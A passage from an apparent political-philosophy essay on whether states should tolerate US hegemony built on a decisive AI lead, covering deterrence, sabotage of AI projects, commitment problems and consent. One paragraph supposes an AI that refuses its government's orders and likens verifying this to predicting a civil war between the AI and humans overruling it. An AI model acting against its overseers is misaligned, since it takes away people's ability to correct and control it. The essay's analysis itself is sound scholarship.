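Nuclear weapons may be a stronger obstacle to AI hegemony. An attacker who could destroy or intercept 95 per cent of France's warheads would still face 14 or 15, and one who stopped 99 per cent would still face about three. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk even one major city to win a war with China, so a hegemon would have to be able to stop nearly every warhead and be sure that it could. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help by finding submarines in a "transparent ocean", tracking mobile launchers or running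 a missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report both views without choosing between them, and compare people asking this question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Most countries have no nuclear warheads, but they would still benefit if Fearon is right. If the United States could not disarm China, China would remain a possible patron for other countries, and Washington would have some reason to keep its allies content.

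Rivals might also stop a bid for supremacy before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing towards a strategic monopoly could spy on the project, bribe or blackmail its staff, damage its software, attack its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. Moving the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary data centres, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already works as a deterrent.

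Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. The threat of attack would be more credible if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, but by then there might be little time left. Only a few states could make the threat, and Brazil is not one of them.

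Even a very advanced AI would still need factories, power stations and people willing to use it. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the most brilliant invention has to get through procurement and production. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think dominance will be very hard to achieve because the leading powers still need foreign resources and partners, and because it is difficult to get AI adopted. Forethought's plan for the middle powers makes a similar economic argument. AI earns money only in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and brands, and most of these are outside the United States, so much of the gain might go to other countries.

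Ahmed and Chorev also expect the gap between the great powers and the middle powers to widen, perhaps at the same time. The leader might then gain a great deal of power over Japan even if it failed to dominate China.

### How large the lead was in late 2026

By most public measures the American lead over China is small. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent by the autumn, down from 9 per cent in May. The 3 per cent figure comes from tests on which the Chinese company DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

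Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the leading Chinese open-weight models matched the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. These tests covered only cyber tasks, so the lag could differ for other work.

None of this looks like a decisive lead, and the rankings also change quickly. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. But public rankings leave out models that companies keep for themselves or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They also measure models, not what countries can do with them. Private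 investment in American AI was more than twenty times China's disclosed total in 2025, although the Stanford report warns that the disclosed total probably understates Chinese spending because the state funds so much.

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI made research faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expect that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade unless there is an agreement to slow down. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead almost six years.

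Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of research, the present gap amounts to far less than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War. Matching that would take a lead of two or three years at the faster pace, which is about the upper end of the one to three years he considers decisive. The gap might grow, though, because the leading country would get the faster research first.

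### Which verdict fits which lead

Nearly every state already depends on foreign AI models, and this differs from its dependence on the dollar or a nuclear umbrella only in degree. The harm from losing a supplier is limited, and for ordinary uses it is fairly small. A hospital that broke with its American supplier could run a Chinese open-weight model that was perhaps half a year behind. The potential harm is greater for chips, and it was greater for the organisations that lost Mythos 5 in June, since no substitute was as good. Still, they could complain and wait, and they regained access.

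A large but contestable lead would be something like subnuclear dominance. The United States might, for example, be able to defeat any conventional army and shut down any country's power grid, but not disarm Russia or China. The ceiling on domination would rise steeply for states with no deterrent of their own. It would not disappear, because Washington would still worry about driving them towards Beijing and would still need some of what they make. This is a difference of degree, though perhaps a larger one than people who tolerate the present order should accept. It would also vary from state to state, and a country that no rival wanted to protect might lose its ceiling altogether, as Hungary in effect did in 1956.

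A decisive advantage would differ in kind from the domination states already accept, because it would remove the limit on how far any state could be dominated. Step 3 would therefore be false, however the hegemon used its power.

A defender of the argument can reply that this last case is improbable, and Fearon's doubts and the size of the present lead are good reasons to think so. But the reply conflicts with the usual case for American supremacy. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so great that adversaries have no option but to accept American terms. The comparison with NATO or the dollar today no longer holds if the United States gets such a lead. It is much fairer if rivals can contest the lead, but then they could refuse the terms.

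### Could a hegemon bind itself?

The defender can still hope that a state with a decisive advantage would limit its own power, as Ikenberry says the United States did after 1945. But in Ikenberry's account, the winner of a war limits itself because it expects its lead to shrink, and a state that expected to stay ahead forever would not have that motive.

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a war to stop it from getting such AI. They identify two difficulties. A penalty large enough to deter the United States now might be trivial once it had a decisive advantage. A government's intentions also change, because new people take office and because great power may change the people who have it.

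Most of the usual ways to make a promise believable run into one or both of these difficulties. If a president publicly promised restraint and a successor broke the promise to the country's apparent benefit, American voters might not punish the successor, and foreigners might no longer be able to. Spending money to prove good faith would prove little, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war and would spend it too.

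Patell and Guest are more hopeful about assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. Suppose it deposited a trillion dollars on these terms, about 3 per cent of its annual output today. If AI made the American economy grow by 30 per cent a year, the deposit would equal about a quarter of 1 per cent of annual output ten years later, and losing it would matter little.

The strongest commitment would be an AI that refuses to help the United States crush the middle powers, which Forethought wants those countries to press for. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Other governments would also have to verify that the United States had no secret data centre running a system that would comply, that the AI's ordinary scientific work was not producing new weapons, and that each generation of AI would pass the rule on to the next. Forethought compares checking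 all this to predicting who would win a civil war between the AI and the humans who wanted to overrule it.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible under realistic conditions, because adversaries will not be certain that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. They may need only a little reassurance to decide against war, which is a good reason for Washington to offer it. But Patell and Guest set a low standard, since a state could be sure of its survival and still have to take orders about its trade, weapons and laboratories. Judging an attack unlikely also doesn't give a government any means of stopping one.

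In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to do something similar by leaving their data centres open to attack. Forethought suggests that allies could demand "kill switches" on American data centres and use them if Washington cut off their access to AI. Such an arrangement would restrain the United States without relying on its goodwill, but only by denying it a decisive advantage. It would also have to be harder to undo than the 1972 treaty, which the United States left in 2002 after giving six months' notice. The allies would need to get their switches while the United States still wanted their chips.

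## Whether accepting one inequality justifies a greater one

A hegemon's promises would be hard to enforce, so the case for living under one relies heavily on the fact that states already put up with a good deal of American power. The argument from the existing order then has two steps. The first is that what states tolerate is tolerable, and the second is that more of it would be permissible.

People may put up with an inequality without finding it tolerable, and finding it tolerable does not by itself justify a greater one. Companies that keep using the dollar because they have no substitute have not shown that they find the US government's power over them tolerable. A commuter who tolerates a crowded train because the fare is low has not agreed that the company may put twice as many people in each carriage.

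### Carney's account of the bargain

Governments rarely explain why they put up with a stronger state, but Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did so at Davos in January 2026. Canada had done well under American power. In *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*, Carney (2026) borrowed the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer under communism who puts a party slogan in his shop window every morning. Neither the greengrocer nor anyone else believes the slogan, but he displays it to avoid trouble.

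Carney said that countries like Canada had treated the rules-based order in the same way. They knew that trade rules applied unevenly and that international law depended partly on who was accused. They kept quiet because American hegemony helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security.

This is better evidence for step 2, the claim that dependence is tolerable, than Lake's inference from long-standing trade patterns, because Carney gave the reasons for a choice. But he added that "this bargain no longer works", since great powers now use tariffs, payment systems and supply chains to coerce others. He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon is only performing sovereignty. If Canada accepted American power on certain terms, a defender cannot use that acceptance to justify whatever terms a much stronger United States might set later.

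Some critics think Carney exaggerated. According to Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), Washington never forced its allies to profess belief in the order, which the historian Geir Lundestad called an "empire by invitation". Allies could oppose the Iraq War without fear, and Gerhard Schröder won the German election of 2002 by doing so. Opposition had some consequences, as in December 2003, when the Pentagon barred German, French and Canadian companies from bidding for the main contracts to rebuild Iraq. But Havel's greengrocer risked his job and his children's education, which is much worse than losing a contract.

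Others think Carney left out the order's worst features. Joyce, in *Keeping the (Neoliberal) Sign in the Window*, writes that the order relied on treating the coercion of poorer states as if their own people wanted it. He also points out that soon after the speech Carney supported, with regret, the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Tamil Guardian's *After the fiction*, written for readers many of whose families fled Sri Lanka's civil war, complains that threats to Greenland, not the destruction of Gaza, prompted Carney's admission.

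Both criticisms can be right, since Canada and Germany got an unusually good version of American power.

### What Canada did next

In August 2026 Canada and the United States came close to a trade deal. Besides steel and cars, American negotiators had raised Canada's dairy licences, Quebec's language laws and the purchase of F-35 fighters, according to a newspaper report cited in *Canada rejected US trade deal over 'unfair' and 'uneconomic' demands* (Güngör, 2026). Carney called his negotiators home. He said the Americans had tried in the last hours to restrict Canada's trade deals with other countries, which made it "a question of sovereignty" (Narcity, *Five Things*). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, blamed Canada for going back on what it had offered.

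The refusal was expensive. Washington put a 50 per cent tariff on about 28 billion Canadian dollars' worth of goods, and Canada promised to match it dollar for dollar (Gokmen, 2026, *Canada suspends trade talks with US*). Carney later said that Canada could wait for the next American president if necessary (Fakti.bg, *Carney*). Sahay (2026), in *Canada's new non-alignment*, had written that Carney's strategy included a willingness to bear such pain, because Canada could not find new customers quickly enough to avoid it. The United States took 71.7 per cent of Canada's goods exports in 2025, down from 75.9 per cent in 2024 (NetNewsLedger, 2026, *Prime Minister Mark Carney is diversifying Canada’s U.S., European and Asian ties*).

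Canada has also looked for other partners. In October it launched an alliance with the European Union, which is admitting Canada to the EuroHPC supercomputer programme, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*. In November it extended a tariff agreement with China to the end of 2028. Carney says in The Irish Times' *Mark Carney says Canada has prepared for ‘extreme tail risk’* (2026) that the country has prepared for the "extreme tail risk" of American military action.

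At Davos, Carney told middle powers to stop invoking the rules-based order as though it worked. Nine months later, he and the EU's leaders reaffirmed their commitment to it in the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a government can want rules to bind the great powers while admitting that they don't.

### When acceptance counts as consent

A state's acceptance of a stronger one is good evidence of consent if the accepting state has a real alternative, knows what it is agreeing to, can withdraw later, and shares in the benefits. The benefits matter mostly for fairness, since people can freely agree to bad bargains, but it is hard to believe that a state freely agreed to something that did it no good.

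The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that people do not consent to a government merely by staying in the country. A man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying there when he would drown if he left. But a person can consent even when the alternative is terrible. A patient who will die without an operation can still agree to it, because the surgeon did not make her ill. It would be different if he had poisoned her or driven every other surgeon out of town.

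Japan meets most of the conditions. Either Japan or the United States can end their 1960 security treaty on a year's notice. Japanese voters can read the treaty and argue about it, although their government hid for decades a tacit understanding that let American ships bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. The benefits have been large but uneven. Okinawa has less than 1 per cent of Japan's land and about 70 per cent of the land set aside for American bases. In a 2019 referendum there, 72 per cent of those who voted opposed the construction work for a new base, but the national government continued it.

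Japan has poor alternatives to American protection. *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves*, a Reuters analysis in Prothom Alo from November 2026, contrasts Canada, which could make a deal with Beijing, with Japan, which has three nuclear-armed neighbours and its worst relations with China in years. Most of this danger does not come from Washington, so Japan can consent to American protection as a patient consents to surgery. But that consent does not cover new demands the United States makes once Japan depends on it, just as a patient has not agreed to whatever the surgeon asks for mid-operation. Japan also signed the 2025 tariff memorandum, but it did so to escape a higher tariff that the United States itself had imposed.

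Jamaica did much worse on all four conditions when Michael Manley turned to the IMF. Nobody else would lend the country enough. The United States has more votes in the IMF than any other member, and the IMF did not usually publish the terms of its loans in those years. Jamaicans got dollars for imports, but they had to accept the devaluation and the spending cuts.

Jamaica did try to withdraw. Manley's party broke off talks with the IMF in March 1980, and the shortages got worse. That October, after a campaign in which hundreds of people died, voters replaced Manley with Edward Seaga, who wanted closer ties with Washington and signed a new agreement with the IMF the next year. It is partly fair for a defender to say that Jamaicans chose the IMF at the ballot box. But the vote gave them no say over the IMF's terms, and the alternative was empty shops, so their choice was like that of the passenger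 on Hume's ship, who stays aboard because leaving would be worse.

### Accepting some dependence and refusing more

According to the consistency version of the argument, it is inconsistent to object to dependence under AI hegemony while accepting it in NATO. The objector can answer that she accepts dependence only if a state can end it, which it could not do under AI hegemony. Similarly, someone may be happy to work for a demanding employer and still turn down a contract for life. John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to make almost any bargain except selling themselves into slavery, because that gives up every later choice.

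NATO's treaty lets a member leave on a year's notice, whereas a state that left a hegemon with a decisive lead in AI could not build its own equivalent. The dollar is harder to distinguish from AI hegemony. European governments could not get their own companies to use INSTEX, their channel for trading with Iran without dollars, so someone who objects to AI hegemony because it would be hard to leave should be uneasy about the dollar as well. She could also condemn both the present order and AI hegemony, as Nkrumah would have done, and then the charge of inconsistency fails.

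Someone who objects inconsistently may still be right. Internationale Politik criticises Carney for saying little at Davos about Chinese coercion, days after he agreed a "strategic partnership" with Xi Jinping. The complaint is fair, but it does not make American coercion any more acceptable.

Defenders can be inconsistent too. Many people who find American supremacy tolerable would go to great lengths to prevent China from gaining the same supremacy. They may well be right that the Chinese government would use it worse. But if their judgment depends so much on who holds the power, they also have reason to worry about who will hold American power after the next few elections.

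### Choosing a baseline

The baseline version is right that a government choosing between options should compare them with each other rather than with an ideal. But using the present order as the starting point for that comparison does not make that order just. If a tenant sensibly moves from a very damp flat to a slightly less damp one, her new landlord should still fix the damp.

The defender also has to say which year she is comparing with. AI hegemony would be a bigger change from the order of 2000 than from that of 2026, when an American president had threatened to take territory from an ally. If the baseline is always the present, a hegemon can make its future supremacy look more acceptable by behaving worse now. Small increases could also add up unnoticed. If domination grew by 10 per cent a decade and people compared each decade only with the one before, they would only ever be judging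 a 10 per cent increase, even though domination would be about 2.6 times as great after a century.

### Gains that outweigh domination

The day after Carney's speech, Donald Trump crudely stated the benefit version. Berry and Shelton (2026) report in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* that he said "Canada lives because of the United States" and complained that Carney was not grateful. In August he wrote that Canada "wants the benefits of being a State, without being one".

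Carney himself had listed the benefits, so they are not in dispute, but it doesn't follow that Canada owes obedience in return. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system to entertain their street and who each give up a day to run it. One resident never agreed to the scheme but has enjoyed listening from his window. Nozick thought he could still refuse when his day came. Canada's exporters were in a similar position, because they could hardly have declined the benefits of open sea lanes.

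Benefits can outweigh domination without removing it, just as higher pay can make dangerous work worth taking without making it safe. In August, Carney gave up a deal he thought imperfect but good, partly to keep control over Canada's other trade agreements and its support for French-language culture. His choice is some evidence of how a beneficiary weighs benefits against domination, though he also had to consider voters.

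An AI hegemon might offer other states far more than lower tariffs. If it could cure most cancers and would share the cure only with states that accepted its lead, few governments could refuse, and perhaps few should. But their reason to accept would be the size of the benefit, and that reason would be just as strong if no state had ever dominated another.

### Falling short of an ideal

Falling short of an ideal is usually no reason to accept falling further short, because whatever was bad about the first shortfall is also bad about the second. Every country's courts convict some innocent people, and nobody thinks this entitles them to convict twice as many.

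Economics offers a more respectable version of this argument. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly normally helps customers, but if its product pollutes, competition may lead to more output and dirtier air. Similarly, a world of several equally strong great powers looks closer to republican ideals than a world with one leader, but small states might suffer more in it if the great powers fought over them. A defender of AI hegemony can therefore argue that a step away from the ideal would be an improvement, but she needs evidence for this because the theorem is equally compatible with the opposite conclusion.

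The argument from the existing order defeats the absolutist view that any domination is enough to rule an arrangement out. Someone who held that view would have to reject NATO, the Security Council and probably every plan for governing advanced AI, including those that several states would run together, so it could not help her choose between them. People who accept some domination should have to explain why AI hegemony would be worse than the dependence they already accept. The most obvious answer is that a hegemon with a decisive lead would no longer face any limits.

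### If every alternative contains domination

The defender's best remaining reply is that somebody will dominate whatever happens. If the United States gives up its lead, China may take it, or several powers may each dominate their neighbours. Skidelsky (2026), in *On Mark Carney and the Fate of Liberal Economies*, supports part of this by citing the economist Charles Kindleberger, who thought that an open world economy without a world government needs a leading power to stabilise it. Kindleberger thought the Depression was so bad because "the British couldn't, and the United States wouldn't" do this in 1929. The world split into economic blocs, and Germany, Japan and Italy went to war for territory. Skidelsky doubts that Carney's coalitions of middle powers could provide that stability, since cooperation alone has not prevented disorder in the past.

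Recent events support these doubts. Internationale Politik notes that when China pressured Japan over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, Europeans and Canadians did not form a common front with the Japanese. Carney's willingness to make his own terms with Beijing also shows how easily a great power can deal with middle powers one at a time.

But even if all the alternatives involve domination, they can involve very different amounts of it, and some are easier to leave than others. Kindleberger wanted the leading power to keep its market open to imports, keep investment flowing abroad and lend in a crisis. Britain did these things in the nineteenth century and the United States did them after 1945, and neither needed the power to disarm every other country. His theory supports this kind of leadership, but not a lead that nobody else could ever challenge.

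Kindleberger also thought that a leading power always declines eventually, because it cannot tax the countries that benefit from the order it pays for. A state with a decisive lead in AI probably could tax them. It might then provide the stability he wanted for much longer than Britain or the United States did, but the taxed countries could not replace it if it governed badly.
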